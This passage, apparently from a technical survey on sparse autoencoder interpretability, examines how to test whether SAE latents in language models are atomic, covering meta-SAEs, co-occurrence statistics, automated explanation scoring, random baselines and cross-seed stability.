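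A trained meta-SAE would do better even on random data, because it can fit its directions to the vectors it has to reconstruct, most simply by copying some of them. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE was 4.7% of the size of the dictionary, so it could copy 4.7% of the directions exactly and use those copies to explain about 8% of the variance in the rest, for a total of about 12%. Copying matters more for larger meta-SAEs. If the meta-SAE is a quarter of the size of the dictionary, the exact copies alone explain 25% of the variance.

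A proper control therefore requires training a new meta-SAE on random directions. Giving the original meta-SAE random decoder directions is not enough, because these cannot adapt to the data.

Evenly random directions may also be too easy a baseline, because real decoder directions probably do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If decoder directions effectively filled only 200 of the 768 dimensions, four of 2,304 random directions within those 200 would capture about a quarter of the variance. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises a similar concern about experiments that push a model's activations along a chosen direction. An evenly random direction is almost perpendicular to the region where activations lie, but a decoder direction lies within it, so the paper adds a control that uses 20 other decoder directions from the same SAE.

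Two other controls preserve more of the real structure:

- **Shuffled directions.** Shuffle the values of each coordinate among the latents. Each coordinate keeps its own distribution, but the combinations disappear.
- **Random directions with matched covariance.** Draw random vectors with the same covariance as the decoder directions, so that they concentrate in the same dimensions. This control is strict, because shared parts can themselves cause the concentration.

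The 55% for GPT-2 small is far above the 12% that copying would give, and it would stay well above chance even if the directions filled only 200 dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model's latents share parts, though a trained control would be better than these estimates.

### Comparing kinds of SAE

Two later papers used the test to compare training methods, both with meta-SAEs a quarter of the size of the dictionary and an average of four active meta-latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with up to 36,864 latents. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. The percentage rose with dictionary size for BatchTopK, as expected if larger dictionaries contain more combinations, but stayed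 roughly constant for Matryoshka.

The 55% for BatchTopK is weaker evidence of shared parts than the same score for GPT-2 small. A quarter-size meta-SAE would explain about 28% of the variance of random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions just by copying, compared with 12% in the GPT-2 experiment. Scores from meta-SAEs of different relative sizes are therefore not comparable.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, call the variance explained the "composition rate". They compared four kinds of SAE, including their own OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder directions during training. They also used a measure of similarity that takes less compute and needs no second SAE.

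### The nearest neighbour as a cheaper test

A composed latent's direction is close to those of other latents that share its parts. The cheaper test finds the most similar other direction for each latent and averages the cosine similarities over the dictionary:

MeanCosSim = (1/m) Σᵢ max_{j≠i} cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here m is the number of latents and wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The calculation needs only the decoder matrix and no training. For random directions, the expected value is again about √(2 ln m / d), which is about 0.10 for 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. For the 49,152 latents on GPT-2 small, it would be 0.17, because the space has only 768 dimensions. A score therefore needs to be compared with the chance level for its own dictionary.

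Korznikov and colleagues reported both measures for SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 4,096 dimensions. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. ReLU SAEs are the older type with an L1 penalty. The last row gives the estimates for random directions, including copying.

| SAE | Composition rate, Gemma | Composition rate, Llama | Nearest-neighbour cosine, Gemma | Nearest-neighbour cosine, Llama |
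|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.527 | 0.413 | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| BatchTopK | 0.490 | 0.461 | 0.354 | 0.327 |
| Matryoshka | 0.349 | 0.323 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| OrtSAE | 0.340 | 0.316 | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| Random directions (estimate) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Improvements look larger after subtracting the score expected by chance. On Gemma, the composition rate falls from 0.490 for BatchTopK to 0.340 for OrtSAE, a reduction of less than a third. But if random directions would score 0.28, the excess over chance falls from 0.21 to 0.06, or about 70%. The gap in composition rate between the two methods also depends on the layer, and was only 0.06 at layer 12 of the same model.

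The two measures can rank SAEs differently. On Llama, the ReLU SAE has a much higher nearest-neighbour cosine than the BatchTopK SAE but a lower composition rate. This may be because a single close neighbour is enough to raise the cosine, while a meta-latent is useful only if many latents share it. In a quarter-size meta-SAE with four meta-latents active per latent, each meta-latent is active for 16 latents on average. A dictionary full of near-identical pairs would therefore raise the cosine more than the composition rate.

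Neither measure is independent evidence once a method has been trained to improve it. OrtSAE directly penalises the cosines between neighbouring decoder directions, so its low score on that measure mainly shows that the penalty worked. The same applies to Levinson's method on the meta-SAE test, because the method penalises decoder directions that a meta-SAE reconstructs easily.

### Both tests on colours and shapes

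The coloured shapes from earlier have known true parts, so they show what the tests measure. The atomic dictionary has six perpendicular directions, so the cosine between any two is 0. The composed dictionary has nine directions of the form (colour + shape)/√2. Two directions that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, and each direction has four such neighbours.

Suppose the meta-SAE has two-thirds as many meta-latents as the dictionary has latents, and ignore its constant vector. The composed dictionary's meta-SAE then has six meta-latents, which can represent the three colours and three shapes. Every latent is then an exact sum of two meta-latents, each with strength 0.71. The atomic dictionary's meta-SAE has four meta-latents, which can capture at most four-sixths of the total squared length of the dictionary's six perpendicular latents.

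| Dictionary | Latents | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Meta-latents | Squared length captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 6 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| Composed | 9 | 0.5 | 6 | 100% |

The atomic dictionary does better on both tests, though it did not on the average φ calculated earlier. However, the meta-SAE still captures 67% of a perfectly atomic dictionary just by copying its directions. The contrast is much clearer with ten colours and ten shapes, where a meta-SAE a fifth of the size of the dictionary captures all of the 100 composed directions but only 20% of the 20 atomic ones.

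Both tests can also miss composition. Suppose a dictionary has latents only for red triangles, blue squares and green circles. Each combines a color and a shape, but they share no parts, so their directions are perpendicular and a smaller meta-SAE can do no better than copy them. The tests detect a part only if several latents share it. In a language model, a latent for a rare combination could look atomic because the dictionary has no related latents.

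Random directions, which correspond to no concepts, do very well on both tests, so a low composition rate is good news only if there is separate evidence that the latents represent something. High scores on other measures may not provide that evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers froze an SAE's decoder at its random starting values, or kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above, and trained everything else. The review concludes that high scores on the measures tested could arise with little learned change in the directions. The frozen decoder did perform markedly worse than trained ones on a more demanding test, in which researchers used a few latents to control a known circuit in a language model.

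### Does a decomposition show that a latent is not atomic?

When the method first appeared on an online forum in 2024, one commenter doubted that it could show this, arguing that because a small meta-SAE can reconstruct imperfectly, it might compress even an ideal dictionary by ignoring whatever is rare. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but that such an SAE might be neither possible nor desirable.

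The commenter is right that an ideal dictionary would not score zero, as the six perpendicular directions show. This is a reason to subtract a chance level, and the GPT-2 result still holds after that subtraction. But the reply has a weakness, because it assumes that the model's features are unrelated to each other. The discussion of *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that a single weekday latent in the smallest SAE split into separate latents for each day in a large one. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days. A meta-SAE could therefore decompose "Monday" into "weekday" and a remainder. But the language model may well use Monday as a unit and represent the seven days with similar directions because they behave alike. A score above chance shows that directions share parts, but not whether the SAE combined features that the model keeps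 separate or the model's own features are related.

The same commenter pointed out that one could equally describe a large SAE's latents as combinations of a smaller SAE's latents. The researchers agreed, and their comparison with the 3,072-latent SAE supports this. They expected similar results from other methods, such as expressing each large-SAE direction as a sparse sum of small-SAE directions. They saw the advantages of a meta-SAE as practical, since it takes less compute to train than a small SAE and gives direct control over the number of parts. Anyone who already has a smaller SAE for the same layer can use that instead.

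Meta-latents need not be more basic than latents. The researchers said they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. A meta-SAE has the same kind of loss as other SAEs, so it too can use one fewer latent by combining parts that often occur together. A meta-latent for "famous scientists", for example, could be such a combination. The most common meta-latent on GPT-2 small was active on 2% of latents and had no clear meaning.

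The parts also depend on the size of the meta-SAE. With as many meta-latents as there are latents, it would relearn the original dictionary, and every latent would appear atomic. With very few, it could find only the broadest themes. The researchers chose 2,304 after limited experiments, based on how well the meta-SAE reconstructed the directions and how interpretable the results were. Repeating the test at several sizes would be useful, because a part that appears at all of them is a better candidate for something the model represents than one that appears only at 2,304.

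## Testing when latents fire and whether one explanation covers them

A decoder direction determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not which inputs make it fire. A latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles may have a direction that no meta-SAE can break down. The "starts with E" latent that fails to fire on "elephant" has the right direction. To find such problems, researchers have to run the SAE on text. Some tests count how often latents fire together, while others check how well a written explanation predicts when a latent fires.

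### Counting joint firings

Each token in a sample falls into one of four cells, depending on whether latents i and j fire on it:

| | j fires | j does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i fires** | N₁₁ | N₁₀ | Nᵢ |
| **i does not fire** | N₀₁ | N₀₀ | n − Nᵢ |
| **Total** | Nⱼ | n − Nⱼ | n |

The phi coefficient is calculated from these counts:

φ = (n N₁₁ − Nᵢ Nⱼ) / √(Nᵢ (n − Nᵢ) Nⱼ (n − Nⱼ))

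If two latents fire independently, they fire together on about NᵢNⱼ/n tokens, and φ is about zero. If each fires on 1,000 of 320,000 tokens, chance would produce about 3 joint firings. With 100 joint firings, φ would be 0.097.

Counting requires a fixed rule for when a latent fires, and BatchTopK does not provide one during training. An activation of 2 may be kept in one batch and set to zero in another that has more strong activations, so the same token could land in different cells of the table. After training, Bussmann and colleagues use one fixed threshold for all latents, which is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over several batches. Sharing a threshold can change how often a particular latent fires. Levinson therefore used 5 million tokens to set a separate threshold for each latent so that it fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK, and then counted joint firings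 on 35 million new tokens.

Levinson summarises a dictionary by mean |φ|, the average absolute value of φ over all pairs of latents (about 209 million pairs for 20,480 latents). Levinson argues that many pairs partly share a subspace, so their firing is weakly correlated, and that more independent directions should shrink all these small correlations at once.

In GPT-2 large, φ was negative for 75.7% of pairs. The median was −0.0005 and the highest values were around 0.13. Mean φ was slightly above zero, so negative pairs must account for somewhat less than half of mean |φ|. Many of the negative pairs probably involve concepts that seldom occur in the same place, which is not a fault in either latent. Reporting positive and negative pairs separately would be more informative.

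Two technical points affect comparisons between dictionaries:

- **Sample size.** Even for independent latents, the measured φ is rarely exactly zero. Its average size is about 0.8/√n, or 0.00013 for 35 million tokens and 0.00036 for 5 million. Levinson's baseline SAE scored 0.00227, so this noise is small on the larger sample, but both dictionaries should be tested on the same number of tokens.
- **Firing rates.** Levinson argues that a change in firing rates cannot by itself change φ. This is true for independent latents but not for others. If two latents never fire together, φ is −0.003 when each fires on one token in 320 and −0.006 when each fires twice as often. It is therefore worth checking that the two dictionaries have similar firing rates, as Levinson did.

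### How mean |φ| can favour the worse dictionary

Mean |φ| can be misleading, as in the earlier example of the coloured shapes. It was 0.125 for the nine composed latents and 0.20 for the six atomic ones, so the composed dictionary scores better. The atomic latents fire more often, which makes |φ| larger for those that exclude each other.

The problem gets worse with more colours and shapes. With N of each, mean |φ| is 1/(2N − 1) for the atomic dictionary and 1/(N² − 1) for the composed one. For N = 10, the values are 0.053 and 0.010.

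Absorption also lowers co-occurrence. Suppose a parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%, always with the parent. If both latents fire correctly, φ is 0.40. After full absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 20% of inputs that contain the parent without the child, so the two latents never fire together and φ is −0.11. The pair now looks more independent, although the parent's latent has become less reliable.

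Even splitting a blended latent correctly can raise the total. For example, a latent might fire on 1,000 mentions of Socrates and 1,000 of Los Angeles in a large sample. A philosophy latent fires on 4,000 tokens, including 500 of the Socrates mentions, and a California latent fires on 4,000 tokens, including 500 of the Los Angeles mentions. The blended latent has a φ of about 0.18 with each of them. After the split, the Socrates latent has a φ of 0.25 with philosophy, and the Los Angeles latent has a φ of 0.25 with California. The sum rises from 0.35 to 0.50 because each new latent no longer fires on the unrelated mentions that lowered the correlation.

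Levinson accepts that splitting a latent can raise or lower the total, but expects the many small correlations to outweigh such cases. That may be right for a particular pair of SAEs, but a lower mean |φ| doesn't show it. φ is more useful for finding individual latents to inspect. Levinson also calculated φ between the latents of two different SAEs. If a latent in the first SAE correlates strongly with several unrelated latents in the second, the first latent may be a blend. Someone then has to find out what each of these latents means.

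### Testing a written explanation

Large SAEs have far too many latents for people to read through. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that uses language models instead:

1. **Collect examples.** Run the SAE on a large sample of text and record where each latent fires. They used 10 million tokens.
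2. **Write an explanation.** Show a language model, the explainer, some passages on which the latent fires. Theirs received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed.
3. **Test it on other text.** Give a second model, the judge, only the explanation and some new passages, and have it predict the latent's behaviour. They used 100 passages on which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 on which it doesn't.

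The score measures how often the judge is right. In detection, the judge predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

The two methods catch different errors. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers. The explanation "the word 'bank'" would do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token, but worse on detection, because the judge would also accept texts about money. The explanation "texts about rivers" would do better on detection than on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

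They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Simulation, an older method in which the judge predicts the activation strength at every token, reached 0.60 but cost at least five times as much.

Levinson uses a different version of fuzzing. The judge sees a real example and one in which random tokens have replaced the most strongly activating ones, and must pick the real one. Scores run from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0 rather than the 0.5 it would get if the score were the share of correct answers. Fuzzing scores from different papers therefore often can't be compared.

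### Why a high score does not show that a latent is atomic

A composed latent can score as well as an atomic one, because an explanation like "red triangles" is short, accurate, and easy for a judge to apply. Levinson acknowledges that a latent can score higher just by being narrower. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents had higher scores, as we would expect if splitting and composition make latents narrower and easier to describe.

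Blended latents are supposed to score badly, because one explanation can't cover two unrelated meanings. But the loss is small if one of the meanings is rare. Suppose that the explanation covers only the main meaning, that the judge applies it perfectly, and that half of the test passages make the latent fire:

| Share of firings with the second meaning | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
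| 5% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% |

The examples given to the explainer may not include the rare meaning. If that meaning accounts for 5% of firings, a random sample of 15 examples will miss it 46% of the time, and a sample of 40 will miss it 13% of the time. A second meaning that activates the latent only weakly is even easier to miss, because many pipelines use only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from top examples were precise but failed on weaker activations. The score will not reflect this failure if the test passages also come from the top of the range.

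In GPT-2 large, Levinson found a latent that fired on "too" meaning both excess ("too hot") and "also" ("me too"). The explanation mentioned only excess, but the latent's fuzzing score was still 0.727. In another SAE, two latents separated the senses and scored 0.681 and 0.174. Ranking the latents by fuzzing score would therefore put the one that mixes both senses first.

If the explainer identifies both meanings, it can join them with "or". On Gemma 2 9B, Levinson's explainer described one latent as firing on cookies in either food or web technology. That latent scored 0.493, while three latents that separated the two senses scored 0.345, 0.541 and 0.548. Zhang and Wang point out more generally that predicting when a latent fires does not determine how many concepts it represents. One remedy is to have someone check whether each explanation describes one concept or a list.

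Low scores are ambiguous too. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple description, but its effect on the model's output is easy to describe. They also proposed intervention scoring, which measures how well an explanation matches the text the model generates when researchers artificially activate the latent.

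### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of the same latents while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every repetition gives the same scores, and the researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. The first figure in each cell below is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

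| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Scores can reasonably depend on the text used, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. The random choice of examples should not matter, but it changed both scores a great deal. The ten latents with the highest detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. A single score is therefore a poor basis for choosing which latents to study or use for steering.

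Averages over many latents were more stable. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. Even so, the type of SAE never explained more than 11% of the variation in scores, and the procedure always explained more. Small differences in scores between papers that used different procedures are therefore weak evidence about the SAEs.

Fuzzing's reliability of 0.27 is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing scores and human judgement. Under standard assumptions, a score with that reliability cannot correlate with anything else above √0.27, or about 0.52, so fuzzing was probably more repeatable in Paulo and colleagues' set-up. Van der Ben and colleagues tested one layer of each model, with one judge and at most 267 latents per condition, so their figures may not apply to other pipelines.

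They recommend repeating the scoring with new random examples and treating the results with caution if reliability is below 0.5 or if the top-scoring latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. A report should also name the text source, the explainer, the method of selecting examples and the number of repetitions.

### Heavily used latents

A simple average gives the same weight to a latent that contributes to almost every reconstruction and one that fires once in a million tokens. Zhang and Wang argue that the first matters more, because a misleading explanation of it affects the analysis of many more inputs.

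Their argument starts from what a dictionary is for. They want it to provide "atomic interpretable units", and they derive five requirements from this aim:

- Each latent represents one concept.
- Each concept has only one latent.
- No concept lacks a latent.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents fire on any one input.

The first two concern individual latents or pairs, so a score for the whole dictionary depends on how you average them. Zhang and Wang use *dominance*, a latent's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. Across their SAEs, which had thousands of latents each, the ten most frequently firing latents together supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each token.

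Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), works as follows:

1. Rank the latents by dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each. Leave out latents that fire in fewer than 80 passages.
2. Have an explainer describe each latent from its 20 strongest passages.
3. Show a judge the explanation and three other passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. The judge has to put them in order.
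4. Repeat this 20 times, and record how often the whole order is right. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for BatchTopK SAEs, where accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, possibly because those in the sample used many latents per token.

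Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as linked if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average active latent.

The overall gap is small, at 2.3 points, and its size depends on which models write and judge the explanations. On six SAEs, dominant latents scored lower on average with all four combinations of explainer and judge, by 3.3 to 18.8 points. The gap persisted when the researchers allowed longer explanations and when they compared latents that fire equally often.

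Ordinary yes-or-no scoring can miss the difference between dominant latents and the others. On two SAEs where DAME found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same latents found essentially none. DAME also requires the explanation to predict how strongly a latent fires, which is harder but doesn't measure how many meanings the latent has. A latent with one meaning would score badly if its strength varied for reasons that a short explanation can't capture. Simulated data with 128 known concepts provides better evidence that dominant latents are more mixed. In 71 of 105 SAEs, dominant latents were significantly less closely tied to a single concept than the others.

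### Tests without written explanations

Explanations introduce errors of their own, so two recent measures do without them. The first relies on the idea that a latent with one meaning should fire in similar situations. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, describe each input by the set of latents active on it. They then sample up to 1,000 pairs of inputs that activate the latent of interest and compare the two sets, A and B, in each pair:

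similarity = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

This is a formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky that compares what two things have in common with what only one of them has. The paper sets α = β = 1, so the formula gives the number of latents active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. The latent's Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average of this ratio over the sampled pairs. A latent counts as active on an input if its activation exceeds its average during training.

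An earlier measure compared inputs using a separate embedding model, which turns images into vectors. Some embedding models give almost any two images similar vectors, which inflates the measure. The Tversky score avoids this problem. The two measures agreed closely for SAEs trained on DINOv3, an image model whose embeddings are well spread out, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. Filus and Pokuciński tested only image models and models that combine images with text, so it is unclear how well the Tversky score works for language models.

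The score should fall sharply for a latent that fires equally often on two unrelated things. But it would also penalise atomic latents in the coloured-shapes example. In the composed dictionary, every red triangle activates exactly one latent, so any two red triangles have identical sets of active latents and the score is 1. In the atomic dictionary, two red objects have the same shape a third of the time, which gives a similarity of 1. Otherwise they share one of the three latents active across the pair, which gives 1/3. The average is 5/9, or 0.56. The score is lower because a general latent fires alongside many different latents, even if it represents a single concept.

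The second measure, feature sensitivity, captures what examples of a latent firing cannot show: similar texts on which it should have fired but did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 short passages that activate a latent and had the model write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent.

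They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower and 23 had 0.2 or lower. Each sensitivity is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten passages. If the passages were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have a true sensitivity above 0.5. Such a latent is very unlikely to score 0.2 or lower by chance.

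People who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate it.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. Absorption could be part of the reason, since it also creates gaps in when a latent fires and becomes more common with width. However, Tian and colleagues excluded from this comparison latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the passage was shortened, which removed 79% of latents in the widest SAEs.

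High sensitivity does not show that a latent is atomic either. A "red triangle" latent combines two concepts, but new passages about red triangles should activate it every time. A blended latent can also score high, because the model that writes the passages is given examples of both meanings and can imitate both.

### Comparison with random baselines

A high score means little if an SAE with random parts scores just as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran the frozen-decoder experiments mentioned earlier in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Their main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They tested a frozen decoder, a "soft-frozen" decoder whose directions must stay close to their random starting values, and a frozen encoder. The frozen encoder's weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and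 the decoder.

In the detection test, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 latents from each SAE and judged 100 passages per latent. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

A soft-frozen direction is far from random, however. It can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Detection also depends on the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and the SAEs with frozen or soft-frozen decoders had fully trained encoders. Their high scores mainly show that detection is a weak test of decoder directions.

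The frozen encoder is a better control for tests of firing. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so training the encoder improves the scores. Even so, a random encoder produced many latents that a language model could describe.

The language model itself can also have random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such versions of Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and in many settings the interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that an untrained model still carries information about which words it received, so an SAE can learn latents for particular words. These latents are easy to explain, but they don't show anything about what a model has learned.

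Data with known features allow a more direct test. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK matched 43% and the other three types matched 7–9%, mostly the most common features. The simulation has 32 times as many features as dimensions and treats the features as independent, so these percentages may not apply to language models. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well even when almost all its latents are wrong.

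### Choosing a combination of tests

These tests miss different problems, so it makes sense to combine at least one test of decoder directions, detection with repeated draws, and a test for missed cases. Each result also needs a random baseline that matches the part of the latent being tested. The costs of detection and fuzzing are 2024 estimates for scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

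| Test | What it can detect | What can fool it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SAE | Decoder directions that share parts | Copying by a large meta-SAE; related features in the model; combinations that share no parts | Training one small SAE |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine | Pairs of similar directions | Random directions; combinations that share no parts | One calculation on the decoder matrix |
| Mean size of φ | Latents whose firing is correlated | Composition, absorption and blending can all lower it | Tens of millions of tokens and a count for every pair |
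| Detection | Latents that fire in contexts their explanation doesn't cover | Narrow latents; rare second meanings; explanations with "or" | About $590 per 100,000 latents |
| Fuzzing | Latents that fire on tokens their explanation doesn't cover | The same, plus explanations that name a token but not its context | About $680 per 100,000 latents |
| DAME | Poorly explained latents among the most heavily used | Narrow latents; single-meaning latents whose strength is hard to predict | 80 explanations and 1,600 ranking questions per SAE |
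| Tversky score | Latents that fire in dissimilar situations | Composed latents score high and general ones low | Up to 1,000 comparisons per latent, with no language model as judge |
| Feature sensitivity | Latents that miss inputs they should fire on | Composed and blended latents can score high | One text-generation request per latent |
| Random baseline | Scores that an SAE can reach without learning the part under test | Baselines that leave the relevant part free to learn | Training another SAE, about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for Korznikov and colleagues |

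## Checking whether there is a fixed set of atoms to find

The tests so far measure how far a dictionary is from atomic, but they don't show that the model has a single set of atoms to find. If several dictionaries describe the model equally well but divide it up differently, whether a latent looks atomic depends partly on the training run. SAEs that differ only in their random starting values do learn partly different latents. But Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the assumption that atoms exist, and their experiments support all three.

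### SAEs with different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

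Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. The research group EleutherAI reported 53% for the same set-up in an earlier blog post on the work, so the exact figure deserves little weight. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

Some of these unshared latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest partner in the other SAE was unrelated. A single training run therefore misses some concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

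In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the others. Their matching rule was more lenient, because only the decoder directions had to match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

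The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for the difference in firing rates, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

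Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference. An SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62 had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained less of the variance (83.3%, compared with 89.2% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents).

Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs started from different values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may partly explain the similarities between those SAEs. *Aligned Training* also attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to shared starting values.

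### A theory in which atoms exist

Peng and colleagues start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that the model's vector for any input x is exactly

f(x) = A z(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

The columns of A are the M atomic directions, each of length one, and z(x) lists their strengths. For any input, at most K strengths are positive and the rest are zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that any combination of up to 2K atoms with coefficients v has length at least γ‖v‖, for some fixed γ > 0. Two different lists with at most K positive strengths then can't produce the same vector, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to 2K atoms with nonzero coefficients but length zero.

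Their first theorem compares this atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that reproduces f exactly and meets the same kind of conditions. Suppose the other dictionary has m directions and uses at most k at once. If the data are rich enough, then:

- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are identical except for the order of their entries.
- If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K, so some input needs at least twice as many active directions.

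The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary with the same K. One could add composed latents to the atoms, use them for some inputs, and still get an exact reconstruction.

On each input where no atoms outside a given set of K are active, the strengths of those K atoms define a point in K-dimensional space. "Rich enough" means that, for every set of K atoms, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces, such as lines or planes through the origin, contains all these points. Every set of K atoms must therefore occur together, in freely varying proportions.

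The coloured shapes violate this condition in two ways. They have M = 6 atoms and K = 2, so all 15 pairs of atoms would have to occur, but only nine do, because no object is both red and green or both a circle and a square. Within each of those nine pairs, both strengths are always 1, so the only point is (1, 1), which lies on a line. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the composed dictionary reproduces every object exactly with k = 1, which is smaller than K.

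The trouble here comes from the equal strengths, not the missing pairs. If colour and shape vary independently in strength, each of the nine kinds of object fills out a plane. An exact dictionary with six directions and k = 2 needs two directions in each plane, or 18 in total, counting a direction once for each plane it lies in. An atom such as "red" lies in three of the planes, while any other direction lies in at most one. Six directions can therefore reach 18 only if they are the six atoms, so the atoms are again the unique solution of that size, even though red and green still never occur together.

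The richness condition is thus sufficient but not always necessary. This matters because no language model is likely to meet it. With 131,072 atoms and K = 128, the atoms in each of about 10⁴³⁹ sets would have to occur together, including many sets whose atoms contradict each other.

### Common atoms first

A real SAE has fewer latents than there are atoms, reconstructs imperfectly and learns from a particular collection of text. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It states that a larger dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common, provided it allows the right number of active latents.

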